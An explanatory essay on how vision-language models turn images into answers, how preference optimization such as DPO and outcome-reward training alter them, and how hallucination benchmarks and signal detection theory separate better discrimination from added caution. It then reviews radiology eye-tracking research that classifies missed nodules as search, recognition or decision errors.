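# Which stages of a multimodal model's errors preference optimization can correct

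## How vision-language models answer and how preference optimization trains them

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a picture. Such models sometimes state things that the picture does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers often try to reduce hallucinations with preference optimization, a family of training methods that raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. These methods compare answers, and the evidence is mixed on whether they also change how much information a model extracts from an image.

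A model shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue may answer "yellow" when asked its colour, which is the opening example in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026). At least two faults could produce that answer. The vectors that the model computes with may not carry the information that the banana is blue. Or they may carry it, but the model still answers "yellow" because text about bananas nearly always describes them as yellow. The answer that a model would favour from the text alone is called its language prior. Radiologists divide their own misses more finely, into findings they never looked at, findings they looked at without registering, and findings they registered and then dismissed. Working out which faults preference optimization can correct requires knowing how a model gets from pixels to an answer and how the training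 changes that process.

### From pixels to the next word

Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL is one example, and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives its dimensions. The vision encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector of 1,280 numbers, using 32 layers in which the squares exchange information. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors. The projector joins the vectors of every four neighbouring squares and passes them through a small two-layer network, which reduces the 1,024 vectors to 256. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each of these has 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model.

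From then on the language model handles them as it handles text. In the description of *Qwen2.5-VL* that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives, the patch vectors simply sit in the context like the embedding of any other token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

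Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the ordinary word vectors of the question. The language model $f$ reads the projector's output and these word vectors as one sequence.

The projector can be tiny. Lee and colleagues connected a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a 50-million-parameter projector. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with figures from many academic subjects, the system answered 56.8% correctly with the images and 42.3% without them. Random guessing would get 12.2%. The images helped, but the system could get about three quarters of its score without them, so a good score on questions about images is weak evidence by itself that a model used the images.

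Some designs connect the vision encoder to the language model at more than one point. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so fine detail can reach the language model without passing through the encoder's last layer.

The language model processes pictures the same way it processes text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes this process for readers from psychology. Each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. Through attention, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the final layer's state at the last position. If the question follows the image, information about the banana's blue color must therefore get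 from the image positions to the last position, either directly or through the words of the question.

After the final layer, the model compares the last state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (151,646 of them in Qwen2.5-VL) and gets one score per token, called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. If "blue" scores one unit higher than "yellow", it is about 2.7 times as probable. The model emits the most probable token, or samples one according to the probabilities, then appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next. A one-unit shift near the output can therefore change "yellow" into "blue" even if every earlier vector stays the same.

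### Training on one answer, and training on two

After the first, long phase of training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and a model answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each token after the ones before it. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the given answer. The formula has no term for any wrong answer. "Yellow" loses ground only because probabilities must add up to one.

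Preference optimization adds the wrong answer explicitly. The most common method for vision-language models is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and more laborious procedure. In the older one, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible outcome of this second step has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turn that equation round and the score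 becomes

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \text{a term that depends only on } q$$

The last term is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Training a separate reward model is unnecessary because the language model's probabilities define one.

With the image added as a condition, which is how Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write it, the loss for one pair of answers is

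$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m, q)}\right)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the $w$ stands for "wins") and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a fixed copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much an answer's probability has changed from its value under the reference model. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's.

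Suppose the banana example has these invented probabilities, with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues used. The reference model gives "blue" 0.30 and "yellow" 0.60, and other words share the remaining 0.10. Training starts from a copy of the reference, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the model gives "blue" 0.60 and "yellow" 0.30. The first logarithm is now 0.693 and the second is −0.693. Their difference, 1.386, times 0.1 is 0.139, so $\sigma(0.139)$ is 0.535 and the loss is 0.626. The model now favours the right answer, but the loss has dropped by only a tenth. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the score difference with its sign reversed. That factor started at 0.5 and is now 0.465, so training on this pair will keep pushing the two answers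 apart almost as strongly as before.

DPO's loss can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends on the gap between the two answers. Suppose "blue" had instead fallen to 0.15 and "yellow" to 0.075, with the remaining 0.775 going to "green" and everything else. The difference between the logarithms would again be 1.386 and the loss 0.626. Wang and colleagues often saw the preferred answer become less likely in multimodal training, and added a term that penalizes this.

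Real answers have many tokens, and the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over them. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair of answers to the question of whether there are curtains on the window. Both begin by confirming that there are, and then one describes a floral pattern and the other plain white. The shared opening adds the same amount to both sums, so it cancels out of the difference and only the words after it contribute to the update. A model can learn about the curtains from this pair only if it needs the image to choose between those words.

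### Rewarding the outcome

Outcome-reward training is related to preference optimization but needs no prepared pairs. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one as right or wrong, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. The widely used algorithm GRPO, like the variant in *InternVL3.5* (2025), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) used five answers per question and a reward for an exact match. Suppose the correct answer is "blue" and rewards are 1 or 0. If two of the five answers are "blue", the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.49, and each correct answer gets +1.22 while each wrong one gets −0.82. If all five are "yellow", every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.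 For this reason, *InternVL3.5* selected questions for this stage that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time. DPO can use a question that the model always gets wrong, because a person or another model can write the correct answer for the pair.

The two kinds of training also differ in what counts as a good answer. An outcome reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known truth, while a preference label may reflect accuracy but also tone, length or the labeller's habits. Developers often use both. InternVL3.5 was trained first in a DPO-based stage on about 200,000 pairs, then with outcome rewards on about 70,000 questions. The term "reinforcement learning" (RL) can be confusing in this literature because it sometimes includes DPO. The InternVL3.5 developers classify DPO as reinforcement learning on fixed data, and the "RL" in the title of Song and colleagues' paper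 refers mainly to DPO.

### Which weights the training may change

Neither loss specifies where in the network a correction should happen. Training updates whichever weights the developers leave trainable, and this choice varies considerably between recipes. The Qwen team froze Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, keeping its weights unchanged, during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) likewise applied DPO to the language model only. Song and colleagues updated every weight, including the encoder's, and *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) left the encoder trainable throughout. Qwen3-VL's pretraining updates only the projector in the first stage and all weights in later stages.

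With a frozen encoder, the grid of vectors for a given image is the same before and after training, so any improvement must come from what the later parts do with those vectors. Training can improve how well those parts extract visual detail, as well as which answer the model chooses. Lee and colleagues trained their projector further on 1,000 examples of a single visual task at a time, with the encoder and language model both frozen. On questions about which of two pictures more resembles a third, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 57.8% to 84.4%. On matching points between two pictures, it rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. This was supervised training rather than DPO, with one run per task, but the gains are large enough to show that the encoder was already supplying relevant detail that the language model had not been receiving in a usable form.

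### Counting hallucinations

Claims that a training method reduces hallucination mostly rest on three measures. The oldest is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), which compares the objects in a model's caption with human annotations of the image. It comes in two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

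If a one-sentence caption mentions a banana, a table, a bowl and a knife, but the image contains no knife, the caption scores 25% on the first measure and 100% on the second. For the second measure, later work usually counts whole captions rather than sentences.

CHAIR doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out, so the caption "a banana" gets a perfect score of zero for any image that contains a banana. The benchmark *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also measures omissions. Its descriptive part has 1,004 annotated images. *PruneHal* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the model receives the instruction "Describe this image." and software extracts the nouns from its reply. The hallucination rate is the share of replies with at least one hallucination. Coverage is the share of the annotated objects that the reply mentions. AMBER also includes yes/no questions about objects,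 their attributes and their relations.

AMBER's hallucination rate should be read together with its coverage, because a model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. In the *MDPO* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the small model Bunny with their variant of DPO, and its hallucination rate fell from 64.9% to 37.7%. Its coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. That is a poor explanation for the results with a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 24.5% while its coverage went from 51.8% to 52.4%. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods that intervene while a model is generating its answer, and concluded that lower hallucination rates alone are insufficient evidence of better visual grounding. Those methods involve no training, but the warning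 also applies to preference optimization because the measures are the same.

POPE asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?" instead of requesting a description. Half the questions are about objects that are absent. It picks these objects in three ways: at random, from objects that are common in general ("popular"), or from objects that tend to appear alongside what the image does contain ("adversarial"). The adversarial questions are the hardest, because the language prior makes a knife seem likely next to a bowl and a table. Recent systems score high, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of roughly 85 to 92 across a range of encoders. The same encoder at the same resolution scored 84.65 with one language model and 91.82 with another, so a POPE score doesn't measure the quality of the encoder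 alone.

### Telling better discrimination from more caution

A model's score on a yes/no test can improve for two reasons. The model may be better at telling present objects from absent ones, or it may just answer "no" more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who has some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Evidence varies from trial to trial, and the values for present and absent objects overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. In a vision-language model, the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" can serve as the evidence. Adding a constant to the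 "no" logit for every image changes $c$ but not $d'$.

Two rates suffice to estimate both. The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects to which it says "yes". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 20% becomes −0.84). A positive $c$ means a leaning towards "no". A model with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has $d' = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68$ and $c = 0$. The table follows that model through two different changes.

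| | $d'$ | $c$ | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Stricter criterion | 1.68 | 0.5 | 63% | 9% |
| Better discrimination | 2.18 | 0.25 | 80% | 9% |

Both changes cut false alarms from 20% to 9%, so they would score equally well on a measure that counts only hallucinated objects. In the second row, however, the model is no better at telling whether a knife is present, and it has stopped reporting many knives that are there.

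Accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because it still depends on a model's bias toward "yes" or "no". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the example of a model that says "yes" to everything and gets 50% on a balanced test without looking at the images. At the same $d'$ of 1.68, a model with a less extreme "yes" bias ($c = -1$) has about 97% hits and 56% false alarms, for an accuracy of 70%. Moving its criterion to zero raises accuracy to 80% without any change in discrimination. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found a strong "yes" bias in two older models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and attributed their unusually large gains from a correction method to recovery from that bias.

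A claimed improvement can be checked directly against the unmodified model's hit and false-alarm rates at every decision threshold. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) plotted this curve and found that no threshold reached the new method's hit rate at the same false-alarm rate, so added caution could not account for the gain. Few papers on hallucination training report such a curve, though hit and false-alarm rates on POPE are enough to calculate a rough $d'$.

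A higher $d'$ does not by itself show that a model sees more, because it is calculated only from the model's answers. Laubrock compared six text models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, on the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Small classifiers applied to the models' internal vectors separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and the training lowered their $d'$ by a further 0.34 on average. The final stages can therefore change sensitivity in the answers by making better or worse use of information the model already carries. Showing that a model sees more requires examining its internal vectors as well as ruling out a shift in criterion.

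## Search, recognition and decision errors in radiology

A radiologist's wrong answer, like a model's, does not show at which stage the error occurred. A radiologist who reports a chest film as clear when it contains a tumour gives the same wrong answer whether they never looked at the tumour or looked at it for five seconds. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) notes that radiologists fail to report up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest films, though they can see them once someone points them out. Many of these abnormalities are lung nodules, small round spots that can be a sign of cancer. Researchers cannot read a radiologist's internal states as they can read a model's vectors, but they can use a camera to record where the radiologist looked and for how long. Since the 1970s, they have used such recordings to work out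 at which stage the radiologist missed the abnormality.

### Three kinds of miss

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody introduced the method in 1978, when they recorded where readers looked while searching chest films for lung nodules. They described reading a film as four steps: the reader gets oriented, scans the film, recognizes patterns where the eyes stop, and decides what to report. A reader can miss a nodule during scanning, recognition or decision, and the researchers used a rule based on eye movements to tell these errors apart.

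The eyes cross an image in jumps and take in detail during the pauses between them, called fixations. Vision is sharp only near the point of fixation, so a nodule far from every fixation probably got no close inspection. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule used to classify missed nodules. If gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 centimetres on a film 60 centimetres away), the miss counted as a search error. If gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, the miss counted as a recognition error, because the reader had apparently failed to pick the nodule out from the anatomy around it. A longer stay counted as a decision error, on the reasoning that the reader had noticed something there and judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were search errors,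 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

Percentages like these can be imprecise because eye-tracking studies of radiologists often have only a handful of readers. If 10 of the 40 misses in a study were recognition errors, the observed share would be 25%, but the data would be compatible with a true share from about 14% to 40%. The real uncertainty would be larger because misses by the same reader are not independent. With other readers, the three types of error could easily have ranked differently.

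The broader finding, that readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed, has held up better on chest films. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from several later studies. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found an even more uneven split. Seven radiologists read 120 digital chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of the nodules. Eye tracking of four of them on 45 of the images showed that they had fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average and for more than a second in 65% of cases. A one-second cut-off therefore classes 65% of these misses as decision errors, 35% as recognition errors and none as search errors. A measure of conspicuity that combined size, contrast and edge sharpness did not differ significantly between missed and detected nodules.

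### How the task changes the split

A CT scan replaces the single film with a stack of slices, sometimes a thousand for one chest, and readers scroll through them without searching the whole volume. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, cite a calculation that nodules of 4 to 10 millimetres take up at most 0.01% of the scanned volume.

Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, measured how much of the lung radiologists search. Thirteen radiologists read 40 chest scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres wide. On average, their gaze came within about 3 centimetres of 26.7% of the lung tissue, and 990 of their 992 correct detections were in that zone. Each reader's gaze came that close to between 86 and 143 of the nodules. One reader came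 near 100 nodules and reported 47, leaving 57 search errors, where the reader's gaze never came near the nodule, and 53 other misses. Another came near 124 and reported 103, leaving 33 search errors and 21 other misses. Search errors thus made up about half of the first reader's misses and three fifths of the second's. On chest films, they made up 30% of misses in the 1978 study and none in the study by Manning and colleagues.

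Radiologists' errors are also related to how they scroll. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT and found two habits. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the whole stack, then moved to another region. "Scanners" looked all over each slice and moved slowly through the stack. According to Williams and Drew, scanners made more search errors and drillers more recognition errors. Drillers also found more nodules, but they read more chest scans per week, so practice may explain their advantage. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* found the same advantage for drillers, with the caution that this evidence is also correlational. A study of abdominal and pelvic scans that Williams and Drew cite found no difference in accuracy, and Zhang and Eckstein write in *When to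 Drill and When to Scan* that it is still unknown when each habit works better.

The split among search, recognition and decision errors is different again for two other kinds of scan. In virtual colonography, the viewer moves through a three-dimensional reconstruction of the colon. Tomosynthesis shows the breast as a stack of X-ray slices. The table lists Williams and Drew's summary of these studies alongside the two chest-film studies.

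| Task | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules on chest films, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Nodules on chest films, Manning and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Virtual colonography | almost none | most | the rest |
| Breast tomosynthesis, tiny calcium deposits | about half | about half | few |
| Breast tomosynthesis, masses | a minority | most | a minority |

The two tomosynthesis rows differ only in what the readers had to find. A mass is easier to notice in peripheral vision than a speck of calcium, so a reader who skips part of the image is more likely to miss a speck there than a mass.

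In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) suggests that readers may make fewer decision errors and more search errors with volumetric images than with flat films. On a flat film, overlapping ribs and vessels can look like a nodule or hide one. Slices separate them, which makes a suspicious spot easier to judge but gives the reader much more to search. Wu and Wolfe add that the studies needed to settle this have not yet been done. The 1978 percentages describe nodules on chest films, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

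### Whether dwell time can separate recognition from decision

Defining a search error involves some guesswork, since it depends on how far from the point of gaze a reader can still detect a nodule. Wu and Wolfe cite one chest-film study that put the most effective radius at 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees. The line between recognition and decision errors is less certain, because it depends on a single gaze duration that researchers disagree on. Brunyé and colleagues give 600 milliseconds for the early work, Wolfe says about half a second, and Williams and Drew give one second. A missed nodule that held a reader's gaze for 800 milliseconds is a decision error under the first two thresholds and a recognition error under the third.

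A fixed cut-off on viewing time can also misclassify quick decision errors as recognition errors. Experts spend less time on nodules than trainees do, and Williams and Drew report that experts' misses shift from decision errors towards recognition errors. Experts may dismiss fewer of the nodules they notice, but it is equally possible that they reach the same wrong judgement faster.

Cain, Adamo and Mitroff tried to derive the cut-off from the data in a laboratory study that Williams and Drew describe. They recorded eye movements over thousands of trials in which people searched for several targets. The best cut-off for their task was about a quarter of the value usual in radiology, but they found little sign that the errors on either side of it were of different kinds. A model of gradual evidence accumulation fitted better. In this model, a person looking at an item collects noisy evidence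 and reports a target once the total reaches a threshold. They can miss a target because the evidence builds up slowly, the threshold is high, or their eyes move on too soon. Looking times then lie on a continuum, and no particular duration separates recognition from decision. Sensitivity and criterion are still distinct in this model. Roughly, the speed at which evidence builds up affects sensitivity, and the threshold is the criterion.

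A cut-off that suits one task can give absurd results in another. In the last scan of the driller and scanner study, the researchers pasted a picture of a gorilla across five slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and Wu and Wolfe say that these 20 fixated it for 329 milliseconds on average. With a cut-off of 250 milliseconds, a quarter of the usual one second, the average miss would count as a decision error. That would mean the radiologists recognized the gorilla and decided not to report it, which is hard to believe. Wu and Wolfe class these misses as recognition errors, which seems right, but they base this on what the readers were looking for as well as how long they looked.

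Long looks are also ambiguous. Brunyé and colleagues point out that people linger when they cannot work out what they are seeing, so a reader may look at a nodule for three seconds without recognizing it. They recommend evidence from other sources, such as having readers name or mark features as they notice them. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues similarly asked radiologists to talk through their search of chest films. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that, by this measure, fewer misses were decision errors and more were recognition errors than dwell time had suggested. However, talking aloud also reduced the number of misses, so the method changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

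### Evidence that readers register nodules they do not report

These objections weaken the claim that a long look proves recognition, but it may still be true that something about the nodule often affected the reader before the reader failed to report it. The simplest evidence comes from comparing missed nodules with healthy tissue. In the study by Manning and colleagues, readers looked for less than a second at 80% of the areas they correctly judged normal, but at only 35% of the nodules they missed. If the missed nodules had looked just like their surroundings to these readers, the times should have been similar. However, readers also looked for a long time at spots they wrongly reported as nodules, so a long look shows that a spot seemed suspicious but is much weaker evidence that it was a nodule.

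Carmody and colleagues studied where readers looked after fixating a nodule. Four radiologists each viewed ten chest images in six sessions, and six of the images contained a nodule. The researchers counted a comparative scan whenever a reader's gaze left the nodule, moved at least 5 degrees away and then returned, as it might if the reader were comparing a suspicious spot with a rib end or a blood vessel. These scans occurred for 19% of the nodules reported with high confidence, 55% of those reported with moderate confidence, 83% of those reported with low confidence and 86% of those that readers fixated but did not report. By this measure, readers treated the nodules they dismissed almost the same way as those they reported with low confidence, which is consistent with a continuum of confidence and a threshold for reporting.

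Carmody and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of 1.7% on normal images, but this exaggerates the effect because the 1.7% is a share of all eye movements, while the 86% is a share of nodules. A fairer baseline is the number of returns on normal images, which was 59 in 94 viewings, or fewer than one per viewing, spread over the whole film. Returning to one particular spot in most viewings is still far more than chance would produce. The sample was tiny, and readers saw the same six nodules repeatedly.

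Experience seems to affect whether people register a nodule they don't report. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported on a 2016 conference talk that compared radiologists with medical students on CT scans. Radiologists looked longer at nodules they failed to report than at healthy lung, and students did not. The researchers called this unconscious detection. If brightness alone drew the longer looks, the students should have looked longer too. The radiologists had apparently learned to extract information from the image that they did not report, much as a model may encode that a banana is blue and still answer "yellow".

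### Missing the second finding

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. Adamo and colleagues say this can account for up to a third of certain reading errors. The traditional name for this effect, satisfaction of search, reflects a 1960s theory that readers stop looking because the first find satisfies them. On that theory, the second miss would be a search error, and the obvious remedy would be to keep looking.

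The theory that radiologists miss second abnormalities because they stop searching after the first went untested for about 30 years, and the first results gave it little support. Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on chest films with two abnormalities as on films with one, although readers who stop after the first find should finish sooner when there are two to find. A later study found shorter times for films with more than one abnormality, but it limited readers to 30 seconds, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. In laboratory searches for the letter T among Ls, people rarely stopped right after their first find. However, those who searched for less time afterwards missed more second targets, so early stopping probably explains some of the misses.

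Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations that also have supporting evidence. The first is that finding one target may prepare a person to find more like it. In a simulated baggage search with nearly a hundred kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike, and fewest when they were identical, though they still sometimes missed identical ones. The second explanation is that the first target takes up attention and memory. In one experiment, removing the first target as soon as a person found it made the second easier to find. People were also especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, a period when people are known to miss things after noticing a target.

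Eye tracking confirms that different errors cause people to miss a second target. In one of Berbaum's chest X-ray studies, which Wu and Wolfe summarize, 58% of second-finding misses were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors and very few were search errors. In the letter task, search errors were the largest group at 37.8%, while recognition and decision errors together made up 20%. In another 24.3% of misses, people's eyes kept going back to the first target, as if to hold it in memory. Search may have failed more often in the letter task because the letters could appear anywhere, whereas radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur.

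Part of the laboratory effect also came from how researchers measured it. They used to compare how often people found a target second with how often they found the same kind of target alone. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining targets are harder than average, and this selection makes the harm look larger than it is. Adamo and colleagues compare four calculations on the same data. An early method gave an effect of 1.63 standard deviations, while a method that corrects for the selection gave 0.95, which is still substantial.

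Satisfaction of search can also involve either sensitivity or the criterion. In some cases, finding one abnormality lowers the hit rate for another but leaves false alarms unchanged, which is a loss of sensitivity. In others, hits and false alarms both fall, which suggests that readers have become more reluctant to report anything. Adamo and colleagues say that studies with older plain films mostly found a loss of sensitivity, while later studies with computed radiographs more often found reluctance to report. Nobody knows why this changed, though a change in viewing time does not seem to be the reason. Making readers search longer would do little to help those who see a second abnormality but hesitate to report it.

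### Showing readers where they looked

If missed nodules attract long looks, a reader's own gaze could reveal them. Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski tested this in 1990 by tracking radiology residents' eyes as they read chest images. The residents then viewed each image again with circles around every place where their gaze had stayed for more than a second in total. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reports that performance improved by 16%. The residents found more true nodules without adding false positives, and a second look without circles brought no improvement. This suggests that sensitivity increased, since a change of criterion alone would also have raised false positives.

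The circles marked only places that the reader had already inspected and added no outside knowledge of where the nodules were. They seem to have helped the residents use information registered on the first reading, though the residents may also have examined the marked places more closely the second time. Correcting decisions can evidently raise measured sensitivity, so a higher $d'$ after an attempt to correct errors does not prove that the first inspection improved.

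Later results have been less encouraging. Wu and Wolfe cite two papers from 2017, Drew and Williams's *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* and Peltier and Becker's *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. These do not necessarily contradict the 1990 experiment. Wu and Wolfe distinguish telling readers that they have not looked at a region from telling them that they looked at a spot for a long time and reported nothing, and the residents benefited from the second kind of message. People do need some help to know where they have looked. In an experiment by Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when guessing where somebody else would have looked. But knowing where they have looked may be of little use to readers if most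 misses happen after they have looked at the abnormality.

Seeing where another person looked can also help. Brunyé and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice radiographers watched a recording of someone's eye movements over a chest X-ray before interpreting it. They located nodules better than novices who searched freely, whether the recording came from an expert or another novice, as long as it showed a successful search. The recording seems to have hinted at where the nodule was, which would correct a search error on that film. Brunyé and colleagues leave open whether it also teaches novices to search other films better.

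### Making readers search more thoroughly

Making readers cover the whole image is the obvious remedy for search errors, but it has worked badly on chest films. In an earlier experiment that Carmody and colleagues describe, radiologists viewed films either whole or divided into six sections, one at a time. Dividing the film should have made it harder to skip an area, but the radiologists found no more nodules that way and reported 37% more false positives, so sensitivity went down.

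Viewing the film in sections was intended to correct search errors, but it made decisions worse, probably because it prevented comparison. A radiologist decides whether a faint spot is a nodule partly by looking at normal structures elsewhere on the film, which the sections hid. One radiologist in the experiment got around this by alternating between two sections before deciding, and had about the same false-positive rate under both conditions.

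Training readers to inspect images in a fixed order has also had disappointing results. In a randomized trial that Van De Luecht and Reed summarize, systematic viewing increased coverage of chest X-rays but did not significantly improve sensitivity, the share of abnormalities found. Their figures for specificity, the share of normal areas or films correctly judged normal, conflict. One comparison shows no significant difference, and another shows 44.7% after systematic training against 60.3% after non-systematic training. The review also describes a computer program that moved a simulated gaze over the film at random. It matched human readers for the first ten seconds, by which time readers have made about 80% of their detections. After that, humans covered more of the film, but this had no significant effect on the number of nodules found.

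CT may be different because search errors are more common there. Among the 13 radiologists that Rubin and colleagues studied, those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (correlation 0.62). But they may also have been better in other ways. To show that searching more of the lung itself helps, researchers would have to assign the same radiologists to different search strategies.

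Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places in an image. A mark can draw the reader's eyes to a nodule they would not have looked at, but the reader must still accept the mark. Adamo and colleagues report that such marks made no difference to second-finding misses in one chest study, though another study found otherwise. If most of these misses are nodules that the reader has already looked at, directing the eyes can correct few of them. A mark could also serve as a second opinion and change the reader's decision, but it apparently did not in the chest study. Dyes that make parts of an image stand out even increased second-finding misses relative to plain films, perhaps because they drew attention away from abnormalities in the duller parts.

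### Improving recognition

Some nodules are hard to recognize even when the reader knows where to look. Carmody and colleagues showed this by removing search from the task. Two experienced film readers and one radiologist looked at a cross, which was followed by a chest image shown for 60 to 480 milliseconds. They then said whether there was a nodule where the cross had been. Detection improved with longer exposures up to 180 milliseconds, then levelled off at about 84%. At the longest exposure, the readers detected all of the most visible nodules but only 53% of the faintest. A search aid would not have helped with the nodules they missed, because their eyes were already on them. Half a second leaves no time to compare the spot with anything else, and Carmody and colleagues conclude that the information needed to judge a faint nodule lies partly in the normal structures around it.

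Better images can supply some of the missing information. Williams and Drew report that volumetric imaging generally finds more abnormalities and produces fewer false alarms than flat images do. The gain in sensitivity comes from the added information in the images, but readers search for longer and cover less of the image. The extra information helps only if readers can find it. In one tomosynthesis study, readers found tiny calcium deposits better in a single slice than in the full stack, and found masses equally well with both.

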